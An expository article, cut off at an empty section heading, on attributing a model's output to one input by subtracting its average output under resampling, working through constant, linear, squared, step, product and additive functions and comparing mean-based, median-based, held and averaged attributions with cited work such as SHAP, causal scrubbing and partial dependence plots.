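# Attributing a model's output to one input by comparing it with the average output under resampling

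## The question of how much an input mattered

In machine learning, an attribution is a number that measures how much one input contributed to a model's output. One of the simplest ways to compute it is to take the model's output with the actual input and subtract the average output when that input is replaced by random draws from a dataset. Chris MacLeod, Jenny Nitishinskaya and Buck Shlegeris, working mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, put the method in this form in 2023. They were writing for researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. The method applies to any function with a numerical output, and statisticians were using closely related methods decades earlier.

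### Functions, inputs and data

A trained model is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). The same input always gives the same output. This is true even when a chatbot answers the same question differently on two occasions, because the network returns the same probabilities for the possible next words and a separate step picks a word at random. Attribution requires the output to be a single number, so when a model returns several, such as one score for each kind of object that might be in a photograph, the researcher has to choose one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the score of the class under study before it is converted to a probability.

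What counts as one input depends on the model. In a table of medical records, it is a column, such as the patient's age, an example from *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020). In an image it is a pixel, and in a text it is a token, the word or piece of a word that a language model handles as a unit. A function with two inputs is written f(x, y), but most models have thousands of inputs.

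The inputs being studied can include a neural network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes in stages, because each stage's activations are inputs to the stages that follow. MacLeod and colleagues use this to extend their method from tokens to components of a network, such as attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. They redraw the network as a tree in which each path from input to output starts from its own copy of the input. Feeding a different text into one copy then changes only the activations along that path, so a component's effect can be measured as the effect of an input. The output being studied can vary too. In a shorter paper, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee point out that the function under study can be the model's error, a hidden layer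 or any other quantity computed along the way.

The method also needs a data distribution, which assigns a probability to each value that an input might take. In practice this is nearly always a dataset with every row equally likely. By convention, X stands for a random draw from the distribution and x for a particular value. The expected value E[X] is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability, and E[f(X)] is the corresponding average of the outputs. To compute E[f(X)] for a dataset of a thousand rows, we run the model on each row and average the results. Because we average after applying the function, E[f(X)] can differ from f(E[X]) unless the graph of f is a straight line.

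MacLeod and colleagues call the input whose contribution is in question the reference input, x0. This can confuse readers of other papers, because much of the literature uses "reference" for what the input is compared with. Sarpong and Commey, for example, use it for the stand-in with which they compare the input.

### Why the question needs a comparison

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan application a score of 0.8, and the applicant's income is one of ten inputs. The income hardly mattered if the same applicant would have scored 0.8 with almost any income, but it mattered a great deal if the score would have been 0.3 with a more usual income. Measuring how much the income mattered therefore requires a second number, the score under some alternative.

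People seem to reason like this about causes in general. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline by observing that anyone who blames an outcome on a cause has implicitly imagined the cause absent. Tim Miller's 2019 review of social-science research on explanation goes further and concludes that explanations always answer a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something that did not happen. Miller credits this idea to Lipton (1990), and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) takes Miller's review as its starting point. Covert and colleagues trace the same pattern back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference and to what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, in which a person removes one fact from a story, such as the route a driver chose on the day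 of a fatal crash, and asks whether the ending changes.

The choice of Q can change the answer. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) demonstrates this with the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of equations whose solutions move chaotically around two lobes. The paper applies one attribution method to one network using two different baselines, first the long-run average state of the system and then a single state at the far edge of the left lobe. The two sets of attributions look quite different, but the paper concludes that neither is wrong because they answer different questions. It also warns that a variable may look important merely because its value is far from the baseline, and this warning applies well beyond geoscience.

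Published attributions often leave the comparison unstated, which probably accounts for some of the confusion in the field. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that ran six attribution methods on four tasks. Two explanations of the same prediction typically ranked the inputs quite differently, with a median rank correlation below 0.5 (identical rankings would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0). Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to unstated choices built into each method. The reference is one of the five choices they list, under the heading "Compared to what?", so stating it would not settle every dispute. It would at least help readers tell whether two methods disagree or address different questions.

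Covert and colleagues find a precedent for comparing with an average, rather than with a single alternative, in norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller published in 1986. According to that theory, people judge what is normal by remembering and imagining a range of cases, holding some features fixed and letting others vary, and then summarising them. Averaging a model's output over many possible values of one input is a mechanical version of this process. The precedent is fairly weak support, because norm theory describes how people think and allows different people to have different ideas of normal, so we cannot use it to choose the right distribution to average over. It does suggest that an answer in terms of an average will make sense to the person who asked.

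### Replacing an input

Most models need a value for every input, so we can't measure what an input did by simply leaving it out. A function of ten columns, for example, can't run on nine. Some methods train a new model on the remaining nine columns, but this compares two models instead of examining the behaviour of one. In most cases, then, "removing" an input means replacing it with something else. Covert and colleagues counted 26 existing methods based on removal in this broad sense, and sorted them by how each method removes the input, which output it examines, and how it summarizes the results as a score.

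Interpretability researchers call the operation ablation, a word borrowed from surgery. Three versions come up again and again:

- Zero replacement sets the input or activation to 0.
- Mean replacement sets it to its average over the data.
- Resampling gives it the value that it has on another example, drawn at random from the data.

The first two are forms of fixed-value replacement, since they insert the same number every time. Zero is still a common choice. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that eight components of a small language model were enough to produce its next token when every other component at that position was set to zero. Eight components picked at random were not enough on any of 115 predictions. But zero may not be a neutral value for a network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which also used zeros, calls the value arbitrary for the model and repeats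 its main experiments with means to check whether the findings hold.

Resampling makes the basis of comparison clear, because it compares the input with other inputs in the data. Whether it is the best way to choose a replacement is a separate question. The result of a single draw depends on which example was drawn, so the researcher repeats the draw and averages the outputs. With enough draws, the average approaches the expected value.

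Comparing a model's output with its average under resampling was already familiar in machine learning when MacLeod and colleagues adopted it. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) examined several popular methods based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it. They found that all of these methods simulate a missing input by drawing replacements from some distribution and averaging the model's output, and that the methods differ only in the distribution. Merrick and Taly therefore interpret the scores as contrastive explanations, which compare one input with a chosen population of others.

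### Where this formulation comes from

The immediate source is an earlier Redwood Research project, *Causal Scrubbing*, which sets out a procedure for testing explanations of what a neural network is doing. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about which parts of the network carry which information. They then replace activations with those from other examples, in every way that should be harmless if the hypothesis is right, and measure how well the network still performs. If performance drops sharply, the hypothesis has left out something that mattered.

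In the causal scrubbing project, described in the manuscript *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, "this part doesn't matter" means that the part's activations carry no information about the present input that the task requires. Resampling tests that claim directly by substituting an activation from a random example, which has all the usual properties of such activations but no connection to the present input.

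Causal scrubbing evaluates a hypothesis on average over a whole dataset. "Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD", a 2023 post by MacLeod and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI alignment, also uses resampling, but to attribute an output to one input at a time. The post is mainly about measuring the joint effect of several inputs, partly in the hope of detecting anomalous behaviour in deployed models. It covers attribution to a single input in only a few lines, as a review of something its readers already know.

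The companion paper *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) gives the mathematics by extending the Wick decomposition from products to arbitrary functions. That decomposition expresses a product of several numbers as a sum with one term for each subset of them. Each term measures what that subset contributed by taking its actual values instead of its expected ones. Attribution to a single input is the simplest case, where the function has one argument and the sum has one term besides the average.

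The post defines how much x0 matters as the part of f's value that remains unexplained after accounting for "the general behavior of f on the input distribution".

"General behavior" in that definition could mean, for example, the median output, the most common output, or the full spread of outputs. MacLeod and colleagues take it to mean the average output under resampling. The post does not justify choosing the average over the alternatives, but the proofs in the companion paper depend on it because they use the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Medians do not have this property. "Explained" is meant in a narrow, arithmetical sense. In the companion paper, an explanation of a value is a list of terms that add up to it, ideally with most terms close to zero. The unexplained part is therefore what is left after a subtraction, and the attribution to x0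 could be large even if an engineer understood every step by which f turned x0 into its output.

### A running example

Two small distributions show how the quantity behaves. The input X is 0, 3 or 6, and the input Y is 0, 1 or 5, each with probability one third.

| Input | Possible values | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 3, 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Y | 0, 1, 5 | 2 | 14/3 |

The variance is the expected squared distance from the mean. For X the squared distances are 9, 0 and 9, which average to 6; for Y they are 4, 1 and 9, which average to 14/3, or about 4.67. X and Y are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other. All nine pairs, from (0, 0) to (6, 5), are equally likely, so replacing one input without regard to the other always produces a pair that can occur in the data.

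With x0 = 6 as the reference input, zero replacement puts in 0, which is the lowest value of X in the data rather than a neutral one. Mean replacement puts in 3. Resampling puts in 0, 3 or 6 equally often, so one draw in three returns the reference input and changes nothing. For Y, mean replacement puts in 2, but Y only takes the values 0, 1 and 5, and the output of f at 2 need not resemble its output at any of them.

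## The definition, and its value on constant, identity, linear and nonlinear functions

For a function f of one input, the attribution to the reference input x0 is

A(x0) = f(x0) − E[f(X)]

where E[f(X)] is the average output over the data, which in the running example means the average of the outputs at 0, 3 and 6. The attribution has the same units as the output, and it is negative when the output at x0 is below average.

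A(x0) is also the average of f(x0) − f(x′) when we draw x′ from the data. With f(x) = x² and x0 = 6, the three differences are 36, 27 and 0, and their average is 21. Each difference is the attribution from fixed-value replacement, which compares the input with a single alternative x′. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that when the function depends on only one input, any such method that satisfies two common rules must give the attribution f(x0) − f(x′). Completeness requires the attributions to all the inputs to add up to the difference between the two outputs. Sensitivity requires an input that never affects the output to get zero.

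| Function | Outputs at 0, 3, 6 | Average output | Attributions at 0, 3, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| x | 0, 3, 6 | 3 | −3, 0, 3 |
| 2x + 1 | 1, 7, 13 | 7 | −6, 0, 6 |
| x² | 0, 9, 36 | 15 | −15, −6, 21 |
| 1 if x = 6, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | −1/3, −1/3, 2/3 |

### Constant, identity and linear functions

A constant function always returns the same number c. Its average output is also c, so its attribution is c − c = 0 at every reference input, which is what we would want because the input cannot affect the output. But an attribution of 0 at one reference input does not show that a function ignores its input. The identity function returns its input unchanged, yet its attribution is 0 at x0 = 3 because 3 is the average input.

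In general, the identity's attribution is x0 − E[X], the distance of the input from its mean. MacLeod and colleagues describe it in their post as "just how extremal x0 is with respect to the distribution". The formula measures this distance in the input's own units, not in standard deviations (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). The input x0 = 6 is 3 above the mean of X, and y0 = 5 is 3 above the mean of Y, so the identity gives both an attribution of 3, even though 6 is about 1.22 standard deviations above its mean and 5 is about 1.39 above its own. Switching from kilometres to metres would multiply the attribution by a thousand but leave the number of standard deviations unchanged. The attribution therefore measures how far the output moved, but it is a poor measure of how unusual an input is.

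For a linear function f(x) = ax + b, the average output is aE[X] + b. Subtracting it cancels b:

A(x0) = ax0 + b − (aE[X] + b) = a(x0 − E[X])

With 2x + 1 and x0 = 6, this is 2 × 3 = 6. With −2x + 1 it is −6, because an above-average input lowers the output. MacLeod and colleagues also say that linear functions get zero for the interaction between two inputs, which is a different quantity.

The formula for linear functions was already familiar in explainable machine learning. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced a widely used family of Shapley-value methods called SHAP, gives it for each input of a linear model with independent inputs, and credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noting it earlier. The paper makes a small slip by using the model's constant term, b, as the starting value to which we add the attributions to recover the output. For 2x +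 1 at x0 = 6, where the attribution is also 6, this would give an output of 1 + 6 = 7 instead of 13. The starting value should be the average output, 7. The two starting values are equal only when the inputs' means, multiplied by their coefficients, add up to zero, as they do when the data is centred.

### Nonlinear functions

If f is linear, an input at the mean has an attribution of zero, because E[f(X)] = f(E[X]). *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses this equality to work out Shapley values for linear models.

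The square function lacks this property. The average of X² is the square of the mean plus the variance, here 9 + 6 = 15, while the output at the mean is 9. So the attribution at x0 = 3 is −6, which is minus the variance of X. The output at 3 is below average because the output of 36 at the top of the range pulls the average up. For any function whose graph curves upwards, the average output is at least as large as the output at the mean, by Jensen's inequality, so an input at the mean gets a zero or negative attribution. If the graph curves downwards, the attribution at the mean is zero or positive.

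"Extremal" therefore has to refer to the output, not the input. MacLeod and colleagues use it this way when discussing a product of two inputs, where they describe how extremal the value of f is compared with its average. The two readings can differ widely, as the function (x − 3)² shows. Its outputs are 9, 0 and 9, with an average of 6, so the attributions are 3, −6 and 3. The attribution is largest in magnitude at x = 3, the most ordinary of the three inputs.

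The last row of the table is a step function, which returns 1 at x = 6 and 0 otherwise. The attribution at 6 is 2/3 and not 1, because a random draw would produce a 1 a third of the time anyway. At 0 and at 3 the attribution is −1/3, because the function returns 0 there and its average output is 1/3. In general, if the function returns 1 with probability p, the attribution is 1 − p when it returns 1 and −p when it returns 0. If 6 turned up only once in a thousand rows, it would get nearly all of the credit for its output, with an attribution of 0.999, and the attribution at 0 and at 3 would be −0.001.

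The choice of output units can also introduce nonlinearity. Many classifiers compute log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert this to a probability p. Suppose the log-odds equal X. The attributions at 0, 3 and 6 are −3, 0 and 3. The corresponding probabilities are 0.500, 0.953 and 0.998, with an average of 0.817, so the attributions in probability are −0.317, 0.136 and 0.181. An input of 3 therefore has zero attribution in log-odds but a clearly positive one in probability. The two attributions can even have opposite signs. An input of 2, which does not occur in the data but is still a valid reference input, has an attribution of −1 in log-odds and +0.064 in probability.

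The choice between log-odds and probability matters in practice because, when a model is confident, a large change in log-odds produces only a small change in probability. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), removing one cue lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The models in that paper often give their top answer a probability above 0.95, so the paper explains log-odds. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compares the two units on one model and gets a different ranking of the most important inputs from each. It finds both useful, because the model computes log-odds directly but probabilities are often easier to communicate. The definition of attribution takes f as given, so it doesn't determine the units, and a published attribution should at least state them.

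### General properties

Three properties hold for every f that has an average output.

**The attribution averages to zero over the data.** Since E[f(X)] is a fixed number, E[A(X)] = E[f(X)] − E[f(X)] = 0. In the table, the three attributions in each row add up to 0. MacLeod and colleagues prove that the interaction of any number of inputs also averages to zero. We therefore can't average the attributions to find out how important an input is overall, because the result would be zero for every function. We can average their squares, which gives the variance of the output. For x² this is (225 + 36 + 441)/3 = 234. If we take the average output from one dataset and compute attributions for the rows of another, the attributions may not add up to 0.

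**Adding a constant to f does not change the attributions.** The constant appears in both f(x0) and E[f(X)] and cancels, as b did in the linear case. The attributions leave out only a constant. Rearranging the definition gives f(x) = E[f(X)] + A(x), so the average output and the attributions at every value in the data determine f exactly on that data. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) uses the many-input version of this equation, which adds the effects of single inputs and of combinations of inputs to the average prediction.

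**Attributions add and scale with the function.** The attribution for f + g is the attribution for f plus the attribution for g, and multiplying f by a number multiplies its attribution by the same number. Both rules hold because averages add and scale in the same way. For example, (x + 1)² is the sum of x² and 2x + 1, whose attributions at 6 are 21 and 6, so its attribution at 6 is 21 + 6 = 27. Computing it directly also gives 49 − 22 = 27. Similarly, if a forecast is the average of ten models' outputs, its attribution is the average of the ten models' attributions.

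Taimeskhanov and Garreau call this last property linearity. They consider completeness and sensitivity too restrictive in combination, and keep only linearity. They then build other functions from step functions like the one in the table. Once they choose the attribution for each step, linearity determines it for any sum of steps. In the running example, x² is 9 times a step at 3 plus 36 times a step at 6. At x0 = 6 the first step has an attribution of −1/3 and the second has 2/3, so the total is −3 + 24 = 21, as before.

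They also use a classical theorem to show that linearity leaves little freedom in choosing an attribution method. Suppose a method for continuous functions is linear, and its attributions converge whenever the functions converge uniformly. Then each attribution must be an integral of f, which for a finite dataset is a weighted sum of its outputs, so methods that satisfy these conditions can differ only in their weights. For A at x0 = 6, the weights on the outputs at 0, 3 and 6 are −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3.

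### The choice of the mean

The companion paper by MacLeod and colleagues describes covariance, a related quantity, as what is left over after "the best possible prediction" from more limited information, which comes close to giving a reason for using the mean. We can read attribution in the same way. If we had to predict f's output without seeing the input, we would have to name the same number c every time. The attribution is the error of the best such prediction.

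But which prediction is best depends on how we penalise errors. Under squared error, the average penalty is

E[(f(X) − c)²] = Var(f(X)) + (E[f(X)] − c)²

and only the second part depends on c, so the mean is best. Under absolute error the best choice is the median, the middle output. For x², predicting the mean of 15 gives an average squared error of 234, against 270 for predicting the median of 9. The average absolute errors are 14 for the mean and 12 for the median, so the order reverses.

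*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that calling a forecast "best" can mislead when the penalty isn't specified. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always predicted the true mean, while a "pessimist" predicted 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster did much better under squared error, scoring 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist did very slightly better under absolute error, scoring 0.96 against 0.97.

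Gneiting, following a 1971 result by Savage, states that under mild conditions the mean is the best prediction for a family of penalties called Bregman functions, which includes squared error, and for no other penalties. Each Bregman function comes from a convex curve. The penalty is the gap, measured at the actual value, between the curve and its tangent at the predicted value. The curve x² gives squared error. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) restates the result and points out that these penalties are useful for fitting models meant to predict averages. Absolute error is outside the family, but using it is not irrational.

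Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for survival analysis*, propose subtracting a median instead of the mean. They work with models that predict how long patients will survive, where a few very long survival times can pull the mean well away from the typical patient. In one of their artificial examples, the input is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the output is −x, except that it drops by a further 1,000 when x is above 0.99. The average output is −10.5, so an input of 0.5 has an attribution of +10. Nearly every input gets a positive attribution of about this size because of a drop that affects one input in a hundred. With the median, the attribution at 0.5 would be 0.

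Whether +10 is misleading depends on the question. An input of 0.5 avoids a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1,000, which matters to someone pricing insurance but not to someone comparing the case with a typical one. Another of their examples, 1000x₁ + x₂ with both inputs following a bell curve centred on 0, doesn't favour the median. They object that x₁ gets zero when its value is 0, despite its coefficient of 1000, but the median of x₁ is also 0 and would give the same answer.

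Median-SHAP did well in its authors' own test, but the test favoured it. They trained a model to predict time of death from the records of 500 heart-attack patients, and labelled each patient by whether the prediction was above the median. They then trained a second model to predict the label and explained it with ordinary SHAP. Applied to the first model, median-SHAP came closer to these explanations than ordinary SHAP did for age, body-mass index and heart rate, but not for congestive heart failure. On records of 198 breast-cancer patients, it came closer for three of four genetic measurements. But the labels record which side of the median a patient is on, so we would expect a method based on the median to agree with them. The result supports using the median for questions about how a patient ranks, but it doesn't show that the median explains survival times better.

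Ter-Minassian and colleagues also object that comparing a patient with the mean may not compare them with any actual patient, since there may be none whose predicted survival equals the average. The step function is a clearer example, because its mean is 1/3 and no input produces that output. I think the one-at-a-time version of the definition largely answers this objection. For a function of one input, A(x0) is the average difference between the output at x0 and the output at each row of the data, so every comparison is with a real case, even if the average difference equals none of the individual differences.

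If we use the median instead of the mean, the attribution of a sum does not always equal the sum of the attributions. For example, the step at 6 and a similar step at 3 each return 0 two times out of three, so each has a median of 0, and their median-based attributions at x0 = 6 are 1 and 0. The sum of the two steps returns 0, 1 and 1, which has a median of 1, so its attribution at 6 is 0 rather than 1. With means, the two attributions are 2/3 and −1/3, and the attribution of the sum is 1/3, which equals their total.

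We can also justify subtracting the mean by requiring the attributions to average zero over the data. If we subtract a number c from the output at every reference input, the average attribution is E[f(X)] − c, which is zero only when c is the mean output. This argument is not very persuasive, because requiring the median attribution to be zero would justify subtracting the median in the same way.

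The rule for sums gives a less circular argument for subtracting the mean. Suppose that attributions add and scale, that constants get zero, and that the number c we subtract depends only on how often each output occurs. Define three steps, each equal to 1 at one of the values 0, 3 and 6 and to 0 at the other two. Each step returns 1 a third of the time, so c is the same for all three. The steps add up to the constant function 1, for which c must be 1, so each step has c = 1/3, which is its mean. Every other function of X is a sum of scaled steps, so its c is also its mean. The argument works for any dataset whose rows are all different and equally likely. Fixed-value replacement, which subtracts f(x′), also obeys the rule for sums, but the number it subtracts depends on which input produced which output.

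A median-based attribution has the advantage that its sign never changes when we convert log-odds to probabilities, because the middle value stays in the middle. In the earlier example, it is 0 at x0 = 3 on both scales. The mean is the better choice for MacLeod and colleagues because they aim to split an output into terms that add up. The median seems at least as good for describing how one patient compares with others on a badly skewed scale.

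### A correction to the derivative rule

The companion paper by MacLeod and colleagues also contains a rule for derivatives (equation 15) that is wrong. According to the rule, differentiating the attribution for f gives the attribution for f's derivative. With one input this would mean

A′(x0) = f′(x0) − E[f′(X)]

E[f(X)] does not depend on x0, so its derivative is zero and A′(x0) = f′(x0). For the identity function, the attribution is x0 − 3, which has a slope of 1, but the rule gives 1 − 1 = 0. For x² at x0 = 6, the slope is 12, but the rule gives 12 − 6 = 6.

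The first step of the proof wrongly treats the two sides as equal for one input. The left side contains the derivative of the average output with respect to x0, and the right side contains the average of the derivative. We can usually swap differentiating and averaging, but only if the variable we are differentiating by is still inside the average, and here resampling has replaced it. The two sides agree only when the average slope over the data is zero, as it is for (x − 3)².

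The same paper's earlier rule for ordinary Wick products is correct and suggests how to fix the general one. Under the earlier rule, differentiating a Wick product with respect to one variable removes that variable from the product. *Wick integrals* (Bellingeri and Ferrucci, 2025) gives this rule, together with the zero average, as one of several equivalent definitions of the polynomials involved. With a single variable, the product is x − E[X] and its derivative is 1. The corrected general rule differentiates f with respect to one input and also drops that input from the set to which we are attributing. With one input, the set becomes empty and the derivative of the attribution is f′. The definition of attribution and the proof of the zero average do not use derivatives, so the error affects neither. A plot confirms the corrected rule, since the graph of A is the graph of f shifted vertically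 by the average output and has the same slope at every point.

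## One input among several: three quantities that fit the same description

When a function f has two inputs, x and y, we could measure how much x0 mattered by redrawing both inputs, by redrawing x while y keeps its value, or by redrawing x and averaging the result over all values of y. Each method compares an output with the "general behavior" of f, so each fits MacLeod and colleagues' verbal definition, but the three usually produce different numbers.

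### Three attributions for a product

MacLeod and colleagues work out all three for f(x, y) = xy. For any function of two inputs, the formulas are:

- Whole-input attribution: f(x0, y0) − E[f(X, Y)]
- Held attribution of x: f(x0, y0) − E[f(X, y0)]
- Averaged attribution of x: E[f(x0, Y)] − E[f(X, Y)]

Suppose a customer orders x items at y pounds each, so the bill is xy. In the running example, orders are for 0, 3 or 6 items and prices are 0, 1 or 5 pounds. Order size and price are independent, so the average bill is the average order size times the average price, or 3 × 2 = 6 pounds.

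| Order (x0, y0) | Bill | Whole-input | x, held | x, averaged | y, held | y, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 5) | 30 | 24 | 15 | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| (6, 1) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | −6 | −3 |
| (6, 0) | 0 | −6 | 0 | 6 | −12 | −6 |

At (6, 5), the bill is 30 pounds, which is 24 above the average of 6. Orders of random size at the same price cost 15 pounds on average, so the held attribution of x is 30 − 15 = 15. Orders for six items cost 12 pounds on average across all prices, so the averaged attribution of x is 12 − 6 = 6.

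At (6, 0) the items are free, so the bill is zero whatever the size of the order. The held attribution of x is therefore 0, and as MacLeod and colleagues put it, "at that y0, x does not matter at all". The averaged attribution is still 6, because it does not depend on the price this customer paid.

At (6, 1) the whole-input attribution is 0 because the bill equals the average. The order combines a large size with a low price, though someone who saw only the 0 might take it for an ordinary order. The size added 3 pounds given the price, and the price took off 6 pounds given the size.

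An auditor looking for unusual bills would want the whole-input attribution, which measures how unusual the output is without assigning separate amounts to x and y. A customer asking how the size of this order affected its bill would want the held attribution. A manager asking how much more orders for six items bring in, on average, than orders in general would want the averaged attribution.

MacLeod and colleagues describe the averaged attribution as the answer to the held question for "the average y0". Readers could misread this as an instruction to set y to its mean. Averaging over y and setting y to its mean both give 6 for the product, but they differ for xy². The average of Y² is 26/3, so averaging over y gives an attribution of 3 × 26/3 = 26 at x0 = 6, whereas setting y to 2 gives 3 × 4 = 12. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional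 ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, prove that the two procedures agree if the inputs are independent and the function is multilinear, meaning that its graph is a straight line in each input when the others are fixed.

### Which one the 2023 paper defines

In their companion paper, MacLeod and colleagues define a "generalized Wick product" for each set of inputs. For the first input of f(x1, x2), this product is the held attribution, f(x1, x2) − E[f(d1, x2)], where d1 is a random draw. It matches the ordinary practice their post starts from, where a researcher changes one part of the input and keeps the rest the same.

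The terms that add up to f in the post's decomposition are different. For a single input, the term is the expected value of the generalized Wick product (GWP) over the other inputs, which is the averaged attribution. A footnote describes the terms as technically "expectations of GWPs", but readers could easily miss this because the main text speaks of attributing to x0 in both cases. The notation for the pair can also mislead. The GWP for x and y together is their interaction term, not the whole-input attribution, and the decomposition needs it in addition to the averaged attributions.

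The companion paper also proves that we can average over Y first, then apply the one-input definition to the resulting function of x, g(x) = E[f(x, Y)]. For the product, g(x) = 2x, and its attribution at 6 is 2 × 3 = 6. The held attribution also reduces to the one-input definition. Fixing y at 5 turns the product into 5x, whose attribution at 6 is 5 × 3 = 15. Both kinds of attribution therefore have the properties of the one-input attribution, including an average of zero over redraws of x.

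### Why the held attributions add up to too much

At (6, 5), the held attributions of x and y add up to 33, and the averaged ones to 15. Neither total equals the whole-input attribution of 24. We can see why by revealing the inputs to someone trying to predict the bill.

Before learning anything, their best prediction under squared error is the average, 6 pounds. If they first learn that the order is for six items, the prediction rises by 6 pounds, to 12. Learning that the price is 5 pounds then raises it by 18, to the actual bill of 30. In the opposite order, the price raises the prediction by 9, to 15, and the size raises it by another 15. The increases total 24 pounds in either order. The averaged attribution is what an input adds when it comes first, and the held attribution is what it adds when it comes last. Adding the two held attributions counts the inputs' joint effect twice, because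 each includes it, while adding the two averaged attributions leaves it out.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* introduces SHAP with a diagram of this kind, in which arrows lead from the average output to the actual one as the inputs become known. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so here it would give 10.5 to x and 13.5 to y, which do add up to 24.

With more inputs, there are more positions between first and last. To attribute an output to one of ten inputs, we could keep any selection of the other nine at their reference values and average over the rest, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible attributions. At the extremes, the held attribution keeps all nine and the averaged attribution keeps none.

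Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate this with the function x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, where the inputs are independent and each has a mean of 0. The averaged attribution of x1 is x1. The held attribution also includes both products, so it is x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3. If the inputs are 1, −1 and 1, the averaged attribution of x1 is 1 and the held one is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so x1 raises the output by the first measure but lowers it by the second.

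### When the two agree

Suppose that f is additive, meaning that it is a sum of functions of one input each: f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y). The held attribution of x is

g(x0) + h(y0) − E[g(X) + h(y0)] = g(x0) − E[g(X)]

because h(y0) is a fixed number and cancels. The averaged attribution is

E[g(x0) + h(Y)] − E[g(X) + h(Y)] = g(x0) − E[g(X)]

because E[h(Y)] cancels. Both equal the one-input attribution for g. The same argument works for any number of inputs, with h standing for the sum of all the other functions. It does not require the inputs to be independent, provided that we redraw x without regard to y. The whole-input attribution is the sum of the attributions to x and to y, so nothing is left over.

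The functions g and h can have any shape. For x² + y, the attribution to x at x = 6 is 21 for every value of y, the same as for x² alone.

A linear function of several inputs, f = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b, is additive, and each of its parts is a linear function of one input. The held and averaged attributions of the i-th input are therefore both

aᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

For 2x − 4y + 7 at (6, 5), the attribution of x is 2 × 3 = 6 and that of y is −4 × 3 = −12. They add up to −6. The output is −1 and the average output is 5, so the whole-input attribution is also −6.

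The converse holds as well. Suppose that the held attribution of x equals the averaged one at every combination of x0 and y0. Rearranging the held formula gives

f(x0, y0) = (averaged attribution of x0) + E[f(X, y0)]

The first part depends only on x0 and the second only on y0, so f is additive. Agreement at a single point does not prove that f is additive. In the product example, both attributions of x are 0 whenever x0 = 3.

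Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, turn this into a visual test. For each row of the data, they vary one input, keep the others fixed, and plot the output as a curve. If the model is additive, the curves have the same shape and differ only in height. If we subtract from each curve its own average over the data, the remaining heights are the held attributions, and the curves of an additive model coincide.

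They tried this on 1,000 simulated cases in which the outcome was X₁² + X₂ plus noise. The fitted model could include an interaction between the two inputs, but the curves for X₁ were nearly parallel parabolas, which showed that it had learned very little interaction.

### When they disagree

The partial dependence plot, an older and more common chart that Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows only the average of these curves. Its height above the average output is the averaged attribution, which is therefore the mean of the held attributions across the data. In the table for the product, the held values at x0 = 6 are 15, 3 and 0, and their mean is 6, which matches the averaged attribution.

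An input's averaged attribution can be zero even when the input has large effects, because those effects can cancel out. In another simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, the outcome rises by 5 for each unit of X₂ when a third input is zero or more, and falls by 5 when the third input is negative. Each input is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. In the underlying formula, an X₂ of 0.8 has a held attribution of +4 in half of the cases and −4 in the other half, so its averaged attribution is 0. The partial dependence plot of a model fitted to 1,000 such cases was almost flat. Goldstein and colleagues call the conclusion that X₂ has no meaningful association with the outcome "plainly wrong".

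They found a milder version in real data on Boston house prices. The average curve for the age of an area's homes was nearly flat, falling slightly with age. But the predicted price tended to rise with age in areas where homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall in the other areas. The difference between curves reached about 14% of the range of prices.

Averaged attributions of zero therefore don't justify dropping an input from a model, even if they are zero at every value. Held attributions of zero justify dropping it only if they are zero at every combination of inputs. In that case f(x0, y0) always equals E[f(X, y0)], which does not depend on x0.

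In language models, even the sign of a word's effect can depend on which quantity is measured. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a model that scores film reviews from −1 to 1 the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The sentence scored about 0.81, against a baseline of about 0.54. Adding only the word "but" to the baseline lowered the score. Adding it when the rest of the sentence was already in place raised the score, presumably because "but" signals that praise will outweigh the complaint about the acting. The first change measures how the model treats "but" in isolation, while the second measures what the word did in this review.

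### The same choice inside a network

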